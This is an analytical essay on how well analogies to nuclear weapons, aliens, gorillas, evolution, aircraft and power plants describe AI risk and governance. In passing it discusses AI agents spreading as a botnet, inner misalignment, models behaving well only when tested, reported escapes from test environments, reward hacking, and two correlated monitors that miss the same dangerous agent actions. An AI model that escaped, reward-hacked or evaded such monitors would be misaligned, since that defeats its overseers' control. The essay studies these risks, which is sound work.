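
Physicists on what became the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, worried that an atomic explosion might start a nuclear reaction that would spread through the whole atmosphere and cause human extinction. Homeland Security Newswire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* presents their response as a model for AI.

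Hans Bethe, Emil Konopinski and others recognized that a fire started by a nuclear explosion would spread through the atmosphere only if the reactions released energy faster than the atmosphere could carry it away. They calculated both rates and found that the energy would be lost faster than it was released. The first nuclear test went ahead three years later.

The article applies this to a claim by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. In September 2026 he raised the possibility that within six to twelve months a swarm of AI agents could take over much of the internet with a persistent botnet, a network of compromised computers under one controller. The article calls for serious investigation but warns that the severity of an outcome is little evidence of its probability. When extinction is one of the outcomes being weighed, almost any sacrifice to prevent it starts to look acceptable.

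A version of the 1942 question for the botnet is how many new computers each compromised computer takes over before defenders clean it. If the average is 1.2, a botnet of 1,000 computers grows to about 6,200 after ten rounds. If it's 0.8, the botnet shrinks to about 107. Researchers could try to measure this average on an isolated network.

Their answer would be much less final than Bethe's. The physics of nitrogen did not change between 1942 and the test, but defenders can install better software and companies can release more capable agents. A reassuring result would apply only to the models and defences the researchers had tested.

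The article concludes that people who make extraordinary claims about AI need extraordinary evidence, but its example suggests that developers have a burden of proof too. The physicists helping to build the bomb checked that it wouldn't ignite the atmosphere before anyone tested it, without waiting for a critic to prove that it would. By the same standard, before an AI company releases its agents, it should examine whether they could spread out of control, even if nobody has shown that they would.

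### Is there an arms race?

In a nuclear arms race, each side builds weapons because it fears the other's weapons. The United States and China compete over AI, and some of that competition is military. But *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works, finds that scholars tend to reject "arms race" as a description of AI competition as a whole, because AI has uses throughout the economy.

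Nuclear weapons also have a clear threshold that AI lacks. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* argues that a country either has a nuclear weapon or doesn't, and that even a crude one transforms its position. AI's strategic value increases by degrees. A country that falls six months behind may lose something, but we can't use the analogy to estimate how much.

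Game theory is a more precise way to compare the two rivalries. Kluth's September 2026 column, *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, begins with the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, who in 1953 likened America and the Soviet Union to two scorpions in a bottle, each able to kill the other only at the risk of its own life. Theorists often paired this image with the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players would both gain from cooperating but each has a reason to defect.

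Kluth thinks that AI is closer to a situation described by the strategist Thomas Schelling, in which two adversaries hold matches in a room full of gasoline. Neither can credibly threaten to start a fire that would burn them both, but each can make an accidental fire more likely. The corresponding game is Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses.

The difference between the two games is small and important. Here are one country's preferences in each, from 4 (best) to 1 (worst):

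| What happens | Prisoner's Dilemma | Chicken |
|---|---|---|
| It races and its rival holds back | 4 | 4 |
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 |
| It holds back and its rival races | 1 | 2 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a country does better by racing whatever its rival does (4 rather than 3 if the rival holds back, and 2 rather than 1 if the rival races). In Chicken, a country that is sure its rival will race does better to hold back, because falling behind is less bad than a crash. So the choice between Kluth's metaphors depends on whether losing the race is worse than a race that nobody stops. Donald Trump's remark that "whoever wins AI wins", which Kluth quotes, fits the Prisoner's Dilemma. Someone who expects a race to end in extinction is playing Chicken. They disagree about how dangerous AI is, and the metaphor about matches can't show which of them is right.

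AI companies also differ from Schelling's adversaries in their motives. His adversaries raise the danger on purpose, to make each other back down, while AI companies mostly want better products and more customers and create the shared danger as a by-product. This is somewhat encouraging, because a company that gains nothing from the danger itself may accept a safety measure that does little harm to its business.

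In a model that Hatz describes, Stafford and colleagues found that investing in safety can increase the overall risk in a race by encouraging developers to deploy less mature systems sooner. Kluth identifies a more basic limit to all these games, which is that their players are humans who want to survive. Unlike uranium, AI systems could have goals of their own, and Kluth asks what happens when they become players themselves.

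### A second Manhattan Project

American officials have invoked the Manhattan Project to argue for developing AI faster. Gibbons notes that in 2024 a US government commission on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to advanced AI, and that in February 2025 the energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". According to Angry Planet's *Which Way to Armageddon?*, his department also posted that "AI is the next Manhattan Project, and THE UNITED STATES WILL WIN".

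The comparison supports such a programme only if the government would have a well-defined goal, control of the work and enough secrecy to keep its lead. The physicists had a clear goal, a bomb that exploded, but people don't agree on what would count as finishing the race for advanced AI. The US government ran the Manhattan Project, whereas private companies develop most advanced AI and sell access to it. Secrecy did not work well even in the 1940s. Hatz reports that Toby Ord studied the period and concluded from Soviet spying that rivals would stay close behind an AI project with similar security.

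Opponents of an AI race use the same history. The United States hurried to build the bomb partly because it feared that Germany would get one first. But the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022) recounts that Hitler decided against an all-out effort in June 1942, after advisers told him that a bomb would take three or four years. A Common Dreams essay on the bomb's origins argues that, because of AI's dangers, we should abandon the idea that outpacing rivals makes a country safe.

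The German case shows that a government can race for years on a false belief about its rival, though it doesn't show that China is also holding back. Officials should therefore find out what the rival is actually doing before they commit to an AI race, and keep checking during it.

Gibbons argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy, and that the US government needs space and time to deal with the threats from advanced AI. A race would leave it less of both. She does find one part of the comparison useful. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of an AI company can release a model that could eventually harm millions of people. The harm from a model would usually be slower and less direct, but both decisions depend heavily on one person's judgement, so it makes sense to ask whether someone else should have to approve them. Some nuclear-armed countries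 already require such approval for a launch.

In *We Don't Let Companies Own Nuclear Weapons. Why AI?*, Daalder takes the point about private control further. He argues, roughly, that because no company may own a nuclear weapon, and the head of Anthropic compares the most powerful AI to weaponisable nuclear material, governments should control such AI as they control nuclear technology. This is a good challenge to an executive who makes the comparison and opposes regulation, but it can't show that the executive is right about the danger. It also doesn't apply to most AI systems, which do things like write emails or sort photographs and are nothing like a weapon.

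### Treaties and inspection

People who want an international agreement on AI often point out that governments have managed to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. That took decades, and the first attempt, the Baruch Plan, failed. The United States presented the plan to the United Nations in 1946. Under it, countries would have handed nuclear technology over to an international body with control of the raw materials and a monopoly on all dangerous nuclear work.

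Hatz's review gives several reasons for the failure, including the growing Cold War, worries about sovereignty, excessive secrecy and American domestic politics. Boudreaux, one of the researchers she covers, emphasises that the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. He thinks the later Non-Proliferation Treaty, by contrast, became possible only when each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to stop the weapons spreading.

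This lesson applies well to AI because it concerns how rivals react to an unequal deal, which depends little on the technology involved. China would have the same reason to reject an AI treaty that froze an American lead. The other half of the lesson is less hopeful, since Boudreaux sees no shared understanding yet of what a stable balance in AI would be.

How well inspection works depends heavily on the technology. A country can't make a nuclear weapon without highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which are scarce and difficult to produce, and inspectors can measure and account for them. A trained AI model is a file that anyone who obtains it can copy almost for free. Once a company has published the file, inspectors can't collect all the copies.

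The nearest equivalent to uranium is the advanced chips that developers need to train the most capable models. Chips are physical objects with a concentrated supply chain, so governments can restrict and track them. But Hatz reports two limits that Sastry and colleagues identify. Chips are harder to detect than uranium because they aren't radioactive, and controls on them may do little once someone has released a trained model. Chip controls therefore wouldn't recover a dangerous system that had already leaked, though they might slow a country that wants to build a new one.

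Inspectors would also have to distinguish permitted work from forbidden work. Data centres full of the same chips might be training a medical model or one that attacks computer networks. Even so, Hatz cites a study by Baker which suggests that verifying an AI treaty could be about as hard as problems nuclear inspectors have already handled, if the treaty concentrated on hardware and governments developed the methods in advance. This doesn't mean that governments could verify such a treaty today.

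According to Digi24, the *Foreign Affairs* critique also argues that advocates may overrate the nuclear system they want to copy. There has been only one nuclear age, so nobody can test how much treaties, rather than luck, have prevented nuclear war since 1945. In *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, LaRoche and Panda (2026) argue that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than building an international framework. That seems especially true where private companies develop AI, because a government that can't inspect them has little to offer in a treaty.

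### The scientists' duty to warn

Many AI researchers identify with the physicists who warned about the atomic bomb. Amodei has compared himself to one of them, Leo Szilard, and recommends a history of the bomb to his employees, as Digi24 also reports.

*Those Who Build the Doomsday Machines*, also in Common Dreams, draws on the Manhattan Project to argue that people who understand a danger before anyone else have a duty to tell those who could prevent it, because scientists have considerable influence. This comparison applies to AI better than the other nuclear comparisons do, because it holds for any technology that specialists understand first. An engineer can know about an AI hazard that the public can't see, whether or not AI works like a bomb.

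Warnings about a dangerous technology may not work. Szilard tried to persuade other physicists to keep their fission research secret, and he alerted politicians to the danger. Katja Grace, in a study that Hatz reviews, concludes that he had limited or ambiguous success at best. His warning about a German bomb also helped start the American bomb program. A researcher who tells a government that a rival may soon have dangerous AI could likewise prompt that government to build its own.

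Historians also have reason to examine what the people giving warnings stood to gain. In *Strange Stability*, Matias (2026) discusses a book by the historian Benjamin Wilson about Cold War scientists who called for arms control in public, advised the government and worked for weapons-makers in private. These experts may have been sincere about all of it, but they also had an interest in keeping the research going. So does an executive who warns about AI while selling it. Such a warning is a reason to ask for the company's test results.

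### What defenders of the comparison reply

Hatz accepts that AI and nuclear weapons are very different, but she thinks critics often attack the idea of copying a nuclear agency unchanged, which few of the analogy's better defenders want. She identifies three other uses for the analogy: drawing on the nuclear field's well-developed theories of deterrence and stability, learning from its failures what to avoid, and using its history to make ambitious proposals easier to discuss. Serious people once proposed giving an international body control over the most powerful technology of their time, so a similar proposal for AI is not absurd.

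The European Leadership Network's *From nuclear stability to AI safety* likewise argues for adapting nuclear tools. Its example is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, a proposal modelled on nuclear deterrence, in which the threat of sabotage would discourage any country from trying to dominate AI. The essay calls the analogy provocative but argues that it shows why the world needs international governance. Critics could reply that the proposal also shows a danger of borrowing from nuclear strategy, because it would make attacks on another country's data centres seem like a normal part of keeping the peace.

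The reply works against anyone who dismisses the comparison just because AI is software. But even a historical warning applies only if the cause of the old failure is present in the new case. The rejection of the Baruch Plan is relevant because countries still resent deals that lock in a rival's lead. If the plan had failed only because inspectors couldn't find uranium mines, we could learn little about AI from it.

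Hatz is also defending scholars' use of the analogy in long works, where they have room to list the differences. Someone who hears only that AI is like nuclear weapons may picture a few devices in guarded bunkers under a president's control, which is a poor guide to software that companies release to the public. A speaker who wants to use the Baruch Plan can avoid giving that impression by first saying that rivals will reject a treaty they think is unfair, and then citing the plan's history as evidence.

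## Do comparisons with other species, evolution and aircraft hold up?

People who worry about losing control of AI often compare it with living things rather than nuclear weapons, because a nuclear weapon has no aims of its own. These comparisons concern what an AI system might try to do. Others compare AI with aeroplanes, bridges and reactors to discuss how careful its makers ought to be.

### Aliens and gorillas

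Stuart Russell, a computer scientist and co-author of a standard AI textbook, has said that advanced AI is "sort of" like inviting a superior alien species to be our slaves forever. Matthew Barnett's essay *Against most, but not all, AI risk analogies* (2024) lists this among ten comparisons and warns against relying on them. The argument behind Russell's comparison is that people couldn't expect to control a more capable species whose aims they didn't understand, and that advanced AI would put them in the same position. This assumes that an AI system's aims would be about as foreign to us as an alien's.

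Aliens would have evolved without any contact with us, whereas developers train AI models on human writing, test them and can hold back the ones that behave badly. Barnett expects AIs to share many of our concepts as a result. This weakens the comparison with aliens a good deal, but part of it still holds. A system could understand what people want without having the same aims, just as a fraudster usually understands his victims' hopes very well without sharing them.

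In 2014, Stephen Hawking, Russell and two other scientists used aliens to make a more modest point in a newspaper article. They argued that if a superior civilisation told us it would arrive in a few decades, we wouldn't just wait for it. This argument needs only a fair chance that superhuman AI is coming and a lot at stake if it does, whatever the aliens' aims are. A sceptic may think such AI is centuries away, but that is at least a disagreement about AI itself.

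In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell describes the "gorilla problem". Gorillas and humans descend from the same ancestors, and the survival of gorillas now depends mostly on what humans do. Clearing forests for farmland was enough to bring this about, without any hatred of gorillas. If humans have this power because they are more intelligent, something more intelligent than humans could leave us just as dependent on it.

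Comparing AI and humans to humans and gorillas assumes that intelligence put humans in charge and would do the same for an AI system. One objection is that a person alone in a forest doesn't control any gorillas, because human power comes from millions of people cooperating and from knowledge that earlier generations left behind. This objection is weaker than it looks, since many copies of an AI system can run at once and they start with much of that knowledge.

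A better objection is that gorillas did not make humans. They never chose what early humans would want, tested them or decided how many to keep. AI developers do all of these things, well or badly, so we can learn little from the gorillas' fate about how likely developers are to fail. Humans also competed with gorillas for food and land, and a speaker needs a separate reason to expect similar competition from AI. The usual reason is that almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources. That may be right, but it does not depend on the comparison with gorillas.

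The comparison with gorillas is still a good illustration because it quickly corrects many listeners' assumption that a dangerous AI would have to be malicious.

### Evolution as a training process

The comparison with human evolution loosely treats natural selection as a training process that rewarded our ancestors for passing on their genes. Selection favours genes that leave more copies of themselves, including copies in relatives, which biologists call inclusive genetic fitness. Yet it produced people who like sex and sweet food, rather than people who want to pass on as many genes as possible. Those desires used to go along with having surviving children, but with contraception and cheap sugar, people can now satisfy them in ways that don't help spread their genes.

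Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, uses this comparison to predict what may happen when an AI system becomes much more capable. Training might reward a system for being helpful but produce one that pursues a different goal, which merely coincided with helpfulness during training. Researchers call this inner misalignment. Soares expects the mismatch to appear just as the system's abilities leap ahead, which would leave little time to fix it.

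The argument works only if training shapes an AI system's goals in much the same way as natural selection shaped ours. Quintin Pope, whom Barnett quotes, disputes this comparison because AI developers train a model in one setting and then use the same model in another, whereas no one was raised in the Stone Age and then moved to a modern city. A modern person's brain has been learning from the modern world since birth, so in Pope's terms a Stone Age person and a modern person are different training runs. Barnett suggests instead comparing AI training with what one person learns in a lifetime. This comparison is arguably less alarming, since many children adopt some of the values their parents teach.

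Natural selection was also a much cruder process than training. It could act only on genes, one generation at a time, while training adjusts a model's internal settings directly. Developers can look for an unwanted goal and train the model again. Defenders of the comparison can reply that developers judge a system mostly by its behaviour, so they too may reward a substitute for the intended goal without noticing.

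Human evolution still shows that a process can strongly favour one outcome and produce minds that aim at another, but it doesn't show how often this happens. AI experiments are better evidence on that question. In 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained a program to collect a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of a video-game level. When they moved the coin, the program often ran to the end of the level instead of collecting it. Researchers can repeat this experiment and vary the training, which they can't do with human evolution.

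### Barnett's objection and the replies to it

Barnett's general complaint is that people mistake analogies for arguments, and that speakers often intend this. Someone who hears that AI is like an alien may form a detailed picture of how it will behave, even though nobody has given them a credible model of such a system.

He also argues that speakers choose their comparisons selectively. On a podcast, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra compared training AI to raising a lion cub or a baby chimpanzee, which may be charming when young but maul you as an adult. Barnett asks why she chose a chimpanzee and not a golden retriever. The chimpanzee is enough to show that a well-raised animal *can* turn out dangerous, but to show that AI is *likely* to be dangerous, she would need a reason to compare it to a chimpanzee rather than a dog.

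Barnett accepts that analogies can explain an idea or convey a picture. But he says that anyone using one as evidence should look for all the relevant cases, including reassuring ones, and work out how often they went badly. With animals, this soon becomes a dispute about which cases are relevant. Dogs are gentle largely because people bred them to be, whereas raising a chimpanzee differently doesn't change its nature. AI training changes the system itself, and developers keep the versions they prefer, so in this respect it's closer to breeding. But dog breeders had thousands of years, and they didn't have to worry that a dog was behaving well only because it had worked out that it was being tested. Researchers can investigate whether AI systems do this by studying the systems directly rather than comparing them with animals.

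David Manheim replied to Barnett that the alternative to analogies isn't clearly better. Barnett had described the future he expects, in which AIs work alongside people who inspect and select them, as a simple extension of current trends. Manheim argued that this prediction also rests on intuition, and that an analogy at least makes the reasoning visible.

Barnett had described the passage as a picture, not an argument, but Manheim has a point. Barnett's AIs are "born directly into our society" and become people's friends, which makes them sound a lot like children. He also expected engineering to determine their behaviour directly, which is hard to reconcile with the escapes from test environments in 2026.

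Another reader, RobertM, defended analogies as a fast way to find out where two people disagree, because they convey a lot in a few words. The reader skluug, whose comparison with *The Terminator* was on Barnett's list, said the comparison wasn't an analogy, since the film is literally about an AI that goes rogue. He thought analogies were good for communicating with the public but not for understanding AI at a deep level.

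Chris Leong thinks most people need something concrete, so advocates who give up analogies will fail to persuade them. Where there's room, he would offer two analogies and explain which fits better, or where AI lies between them. For instance, a speaker who compares an AI agent to a contractor could add that the agent has no job to lose, and in that respect is more like a power tool.

Reassuring comparisons need the same scrutiny. On the podcast, Cotra and her host, Rob Wiblin, also discussed people who see AI as a tool like Google Maps and point out that our tools have never got out of control. Cotra answered that programmers decided what Google Maps should do and wrote code to make it do that, whereas nobody produces an AI system's behaviour this way. Barnett agrees that the analogy is bad, but says that thoughtful optimists don't use it and that attacking it is too easy.

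Leong replied that lots of people do think of AI as a tool. "Tool" was one of the two most common answers in the American survey of metaphors, which supports him. Speakers addressing the public therefore have to deal with this comparison, even if few specialists would defend it. The comparison fails for an agent that chooses its own steps, for the same reason as the comparison with calculators.

### The aeroplane with a one-in-ten chance of crashing

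In 2023, Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, co-founders of the Center for Humane Technology, gave a talk called "The AI Dilemma". Harris said that half of AI researchers believe there's at least a 10% chance that humans go extinct because we can't control AI, as BroBible reported in *Half Of Artificial Intelligence Researchers Believe AI Could Cause Humans To Go Extinct*. Raskin compared this to a flight in an NBC interview, *AI 'race to recklessness' could have dire consequences*. He asked the presenter, Lester Holt, to imagine boarding an aeroplane when half of the engineers who built it say there's a 10% chance that it will crash and kill everyone, and Holt replied that he would stay at the gate.

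The figure comes from AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022). The research group contacted about 4,271 people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 738 answered at least part of the survey. The group asked some of them how likely it was that people would fail to control advanced AI in the future, and that this failure would either wipe out humanity or disempower it about as severely and permanently. The median answer was 10%.

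Mathias Sundin, in *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk*, objects that this question had a response rate of only 4%, or about 170 people (0.04 × 4,271). But most of the others were never shown it. AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains that the survey gives most questions to a random fraction of participants to fit in more questions. In 2023, an average of 96% of those who saw a question answered it. The 170 were a small sample, with a margin of error of about 8 percentage points on any claim about "half of researchers", but they were assigned the question on extinction at random rather than choosing it out of interest.

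The question changed as people repeated it. Harris mentioned only extinction and left out disempowerment. NBC introduced its interview with a result from a different question, on which 48% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an "extremely bad" outcome. By May 2023, Manila Bulletin's *The dark side of AI* (2023) was describing the respondents as researchers whom Harris and Raskin "spoke to", so a reader would not know that the number came from a survey.

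### Why a survey median is not a crash rate

An aircraft's crash rate comes from counting crashes and flights. Large passenger jets have roughly one fatal accident in several million flights. If a plane had a 10% chance of crashing on each flight, it would have a 35% chance of completing ten flights (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35), so the danger would soon be obvious to its owners.

Plane crash rates come from counting flights and crashes, and they become more precise as more flights are counted. Nobody has counted anything comparable for AI. The AI Impacts survey asked researchers for their "current best guesses" about one unprecedented event with no date attached. A median of 10% means that at least half answered 10% or more, and at least half answered 10% or less. Surveying ten times as many researchers would show more precisely what they believe, but their beliefs could still be wrong.

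The answers also don't fit together very well. In 2022, the median estimate was 10% for extinction or disempowerment through failure to control AI, but only 5% for the same outcome from AI in general, which includes failure of control. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* calls this weird and suggests that it may be because different people got the two questions. A specific story may also make an outcome seem more likely.

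AI Impacts has since asked the general question again in larger surveys:

| When researchers answered | Cause of extinction or disempowerment | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Failure to control AI | 10% |
| 2022 | AI in general | 5% |
| 2023 | AI in general | 5% |
| December 2024 | AI in general | 10% |

AI Impacts published the December 2024 results in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations and analysed the answers of 1,580 people. The mean answer to the general question was 18.3%, well above the median, because a minority gave very high figures. The survey had three versions of the extinction question, which 1,489 people answered in total. Of these people, 51% gave an answer of 10% or higher, and 26% gave an answer of 25% or higher.

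Opinion may have moved less than the doubling of the median since 2023 suggests. People tend to answer in round numbers, so the median can jump from 5% to 10% when only a few change their minds. On the 2022 question about extremely bad outcomes, the median was 5%, but 48% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%. If another 3% of respondents had done so, the median would have been 10%.

Wording affects other forecasts too. In the 2024 survey, researchers gave machines an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. For automating every occupation, the even-chance date was 2098. Portfolio says the organisers can't fully explain the 56-year gap.

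Researchers also disagree widely with one another. Engineers who disagreed this much about a plane's safety would probably be using different theories of flight. Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, notes that a quarter of the 2024 respondents put the risk at 1% or less and a quarter at 25% or more, and concludes that the field can't agree on anything. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* describes a similar split in a Swedish newspaper's survey of 50 Nordic researchers and experts. Three mathematics professors put the risk by 2050 at between 60% and 80%, others thought it low, and a third group thought nobody knew enough to give a number.

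Agreement wouldn't settle the matter either. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) surveyed 241 language models on the overall risk, but the models learned from much the same writing, so their answers aren't 241 independent pieces of evidence. Researchers' views are also less independent when they have read the same arguments.

Some critics think the survey's respondents are unrepresentative. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face, who ignored her invitation, speculates that those who reply are more junior or keener to be heard. Others suspect that worried researchers were more likely to reply, but AI Impacts has a fairly good answer to this. Its invitation didn't mention risk, and in 2023 people who had given little or no thought to smarter-than-human machines had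 the same median estimate as everyone else, 5%.

Even people who give such figures say they are uncertain. AI Impacts calls the forecasts rough estimates. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, has put the risk at 10% to 20%, but Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) quotes him as saying that anyone who estimates such probabilities is making "a wild guess". Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) explains that inside a laboratory, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty, though hardly anyone would accept that risk from a plane. It then asks readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety telling them before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. This fits AI slightly better than Raskin's version because the warning is about future aircraft, not the one about to take off.

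The researcher Ben Garfinkel thinks that when someone first hears of a possible threat to human survival that is hard to analyse, it can be reasonable to start with a probability of around 10% that the threat is real. Suppose her 10% is well calibrated and further research could settle the question completely. There is then a 90% chance that the research will reassure her. But she can't lower her estimate in advance, because there is also a 10% chance that it will confirm the danger, and 0.9 × 0% + 0.1 × 100% is still 10%. She has a strong reason to fund the research and, until it is done, to avoid steps that would be disastrous if the danger were real.

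The aeroplane comparison works better as an argument that developers bear the burden of proof, as the physicists did in 1942. An airline doesn't need an exact crash probability to ground a plane. It can do so if the engineers can't show that the plane is safe. The survey does show that many people who know the technology can't rule out disaster, which rebuts the claim that nobody in the field is worried.

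She should also mention two differences. A passenger who stays at the gate can usually take another flight, while delaying AI might delay new medicines. But the passenger can at least refuse to board, and most people have no such choice about AI.

### Bridges and power plants

Russell has pointed out that civil engineers don't talk about "building bridges that don't fall down"; they just call it building bridges. He wants AI developers to treat safety as part of the job in the same way. That's a fair request, but bridge-builders can do this because they understand how bridges fail. An engineer might calculate that a cable will have to carry at most 100 tonnes and choose one that breaks at 300, which leaves a margin for poor steel and corrosion. She can compare load with strength because she measures both in tonnes.

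An AI agent has no equivalent of a bridge's breaking load. Developers can count its mistakes in a set of tests, but no theory reliably predicts what it will do outside them. People may also deliberately look for requests that make it fail, and nothing comparable happens to a bridge in ordinary use. Operators can still use safety margins when they limit what an agent may do. If a task should involve deleting about 50 records, the operator can set the database to refuse further deletions after 60 until a person approves them. The limit works even if nobody understands why the agent tried to delete more.

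Nuclear power plants rely heavily on redundancy, such as backup generators for the pumps that cool the reactor. Redundancy helps less when the safeguards fail for the same reasons. Suppose two monitoring programs each miss 10% of an AI agent's dangerous actions. If their mistakes are independent, only 1% of those actions will get past both (0.1 × 0.1). But if the programs come from the same company and were trained similarly, the second might miss 80% of the actions that get past the first. Then 8% would get past both (0.1 × 0.8), so adding the second program would provide little extra protection.

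At Fukushima in 2011, an earthquake cut off power from the grid, and the tsunami that followed flooded most of the backup generators. Giving an AI agent a second monitor of the same kind is like adding another generator on the same low ground, because both monitors can miss the same dangerous action. A hard limit on the agent's access is usually a better addition because it doesn't depend on recognising a dangerous action.

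Plant engineers can also estimate how often accidents will happen, because they have decades of records for pumps and generators. If a plant loses outside power once in ten years on average, and its backup fails once in a thousand tries, it should lose all power about once in 10,000 years. AI developers have much shorter records, and a new model may fail in different ways from the one it replaces. They also can't be confident that they have listed all the ways it could fail.

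Reporting near misses is easier to copy because it helps people find failures that nobody predicted. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report close calls confidentially to NASA, which does not regulate them, so investigators can learn about a hazard before it causes a crash. AI companies could report cases where an agent tried to exceed its permissions and a safeguard stopped it.

In *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe* (2026), Bhardwaj writes that AI companies could learn from how the nuclear industry regulated itself. He describes the largest AI firms as hostages of one another, because one company's recklessness can push the others to follow, and an accident could hurt them all. American nuclear operators were in a similar position after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. They founded an institute that inspects its members' plants and passes on lessons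 from accidents and close calls.

The comparison with nuclear operators works only if AI companies fear shared disgrace more than they want to beat each other. Most American electricity companies had regional monopolies in 1979, so they could share lessons without losing customers to each other. AI companies compete directly and have more reason to keep their failures quiet. The nuclear operators also had a government regulator, and Bhardwaj himself considers government regulation of AI essential.

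### The criticality accident of 1946

In May 1946, the physicist Louis Slotin was showing colleagues at Los Alamos how close a plutonium core could come to a runaway chain reaction. He lowered a metal shell over it, using a screwdriver to keep a small gap open. The shell reflected neutrons back into the core, and the gap let enough escape to prevent a runaway reaction. Atlas Obscura's *The Nuclear 'Demon Core' That Killed Two Scientists* (2018) describes how Slotin's hand slipped, the gap closed and a blue flash lit the room. He died of radiation sickness nine days later, the second scientist killed by the same core.

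Slotin's accident shows that someone can understand a hazard very well and still be careless with it. *Making Sense of the Death Race*, from the online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes a similar point about Max Valier, an Austrian who had built a rocket car, a rocket train and a rocket plane by 1929. One of his engines exploded the following year and killed him. The lesson applies to AI because it is about people, who tend to relax when nothing has gone wrong for many days. But Slotin and Valier are famous partly because of how they died, so their cases don't show how often experts are this careless, and Barnett would want to count the careful experts too.

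The abruptness of the accident is harder to apply to AI. Physicists knew that past a certain point the reaction would grow by itself, and they could measure how close they were. Nobody knows whether AI has a similar point. Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board in September 2026, fears that AI could enter a rapid cycle of self-improvement, Axios reports. Someone who expects progress to stay gradual would expect more warning and more chances to correct mistakes, and Slotin's accident isn't evidence for either view.

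The design of the experiment is a better guide for AI developers. Slotin was keeping the parts apart by hand, so a slip was bound to bring them closer together. Los Alamos stopped doing such experiments by hand and later ran them by remote control. Engineers can also build equipment so that the parts move apart when someone lets go. A company can apply the same rule to an AI agent by making its access expire every hour unless a person renews it, so the agent loses access if that person falls asleep.

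## What do machine-learning researchers and engineers find convincing?

An engineer can make an AI agent's access expire every hour without having a view on human extinction. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) argued that people could also discuss AI accidents productively without invoking extreme scenarios, such as a superintelligent system with the wrong goal. They noted that public discussion had concentrated on these scenarios, which they thought tended to lead to imprecise speculation. They preferred to describe accidents as practical problems with machine learning, in which developers train a system on data instead of writing out rules for it.

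Their running example is a fictional robot that cleans an office. It can go wrong in five ways:

- **Side effects:** it knocks over a vase because going round it would take longer.
- **Reward hacking:** its reward depends on seeing no mess, so it disables its own vision.
- **Scalable oversight:** nobody can check every object it throws away, so it has to learn from occasional feedback that a stray phone matters more than a sweet wrapper.
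- **Safe exploration:** while trying out new ways to mop, it puts a wet mop in an electrical socket.
- **Distributional shift:** it learned to clean in an office, and the same habits are dangerous in a factory.

The vase example shows how a worry becomes a research problem. Suppose the robot earns a point for each job and loses a tenth of a point for every second it takes. If going round the vase takes five seconds longer, the robot loses half a point by being careful. The designer could add a penalty for breaking the vase, but an office contains hundreds of breakable things and she can't list them all. She might instead penalise any change, by subtracting points in proportion to d(sₜ, s₀), the distance between the state of the room now and its state at the start. Amodei and colleagues point out that such a robot would resist every change, including those that people make. It might put back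 a chair that someone had just moved. She could instead compare the room with how it would look if the robot had done nothing, but then she has to define "nothing", which is hard because a robot that freezes while carrying a heavy box may drop it.

Another idea is to penalise the robot for getting into positions where it could do a lot of damage, such as carrying a bucket of water into a room full of electronics. One existing measure of influence depends on how many different outcomes an agent can reliably choose between. By that measure, a button that cuts off power to a million homes and an ordinary light switch both count for one bit, because each has two settings.

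Researchers can test definitions like these in a simulation and see where they fail. They don't have to accept a forecast about superintelligence first, which is probably a large part of the list's appeal.

Researchers can also learn from this approach how accidents happen without learning much about how severe they might get. Someone could solve the problem of the vase and still have no idea whether AI might cause a catastrophe. Amodei and colleagues expected their five problems to matter more as systems became more capable, but they didn't try to show how bad the results could be.

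The list also puts the fault in the system's design. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) matches three of the five problems to real cases and finds gaps in the original framework. Such a framework can easily miss how people use a system. An operator who gives an agent the password to every database has created a hazard, even if the developers chose the right objective and trained the agent well.

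### Engineering and philosophy

Jacob Steinhardt, who co-wrote the 2016 list, tried to explain why researchers disagree about safety in *More is different for AI* (2022). He distinguishes two approaches. People who take the Engineering approach start from existing systems and look for problems that are already serious or are likely to get worse. Those who take the Philosophy approach think about the limit of very advanced systems. They are willing to use thought experiments that would be implausible today, such as Nick Bostrom's paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that makes paperclips at the expense of everything else.

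Engineers and philosophers often agree that something is a problem but give different reasons. For example, both expect misaligned objectives to get worse, engineers because of cases like Facebook's recommender system and philosophers because of conceptual arguments like those in Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. They also disagree about which failures will last. Philosophers tend to think that more training data will fix most of self-driving cars' mistakes, and they worry more about tasks for which people couldn't supply the right data even in principle.

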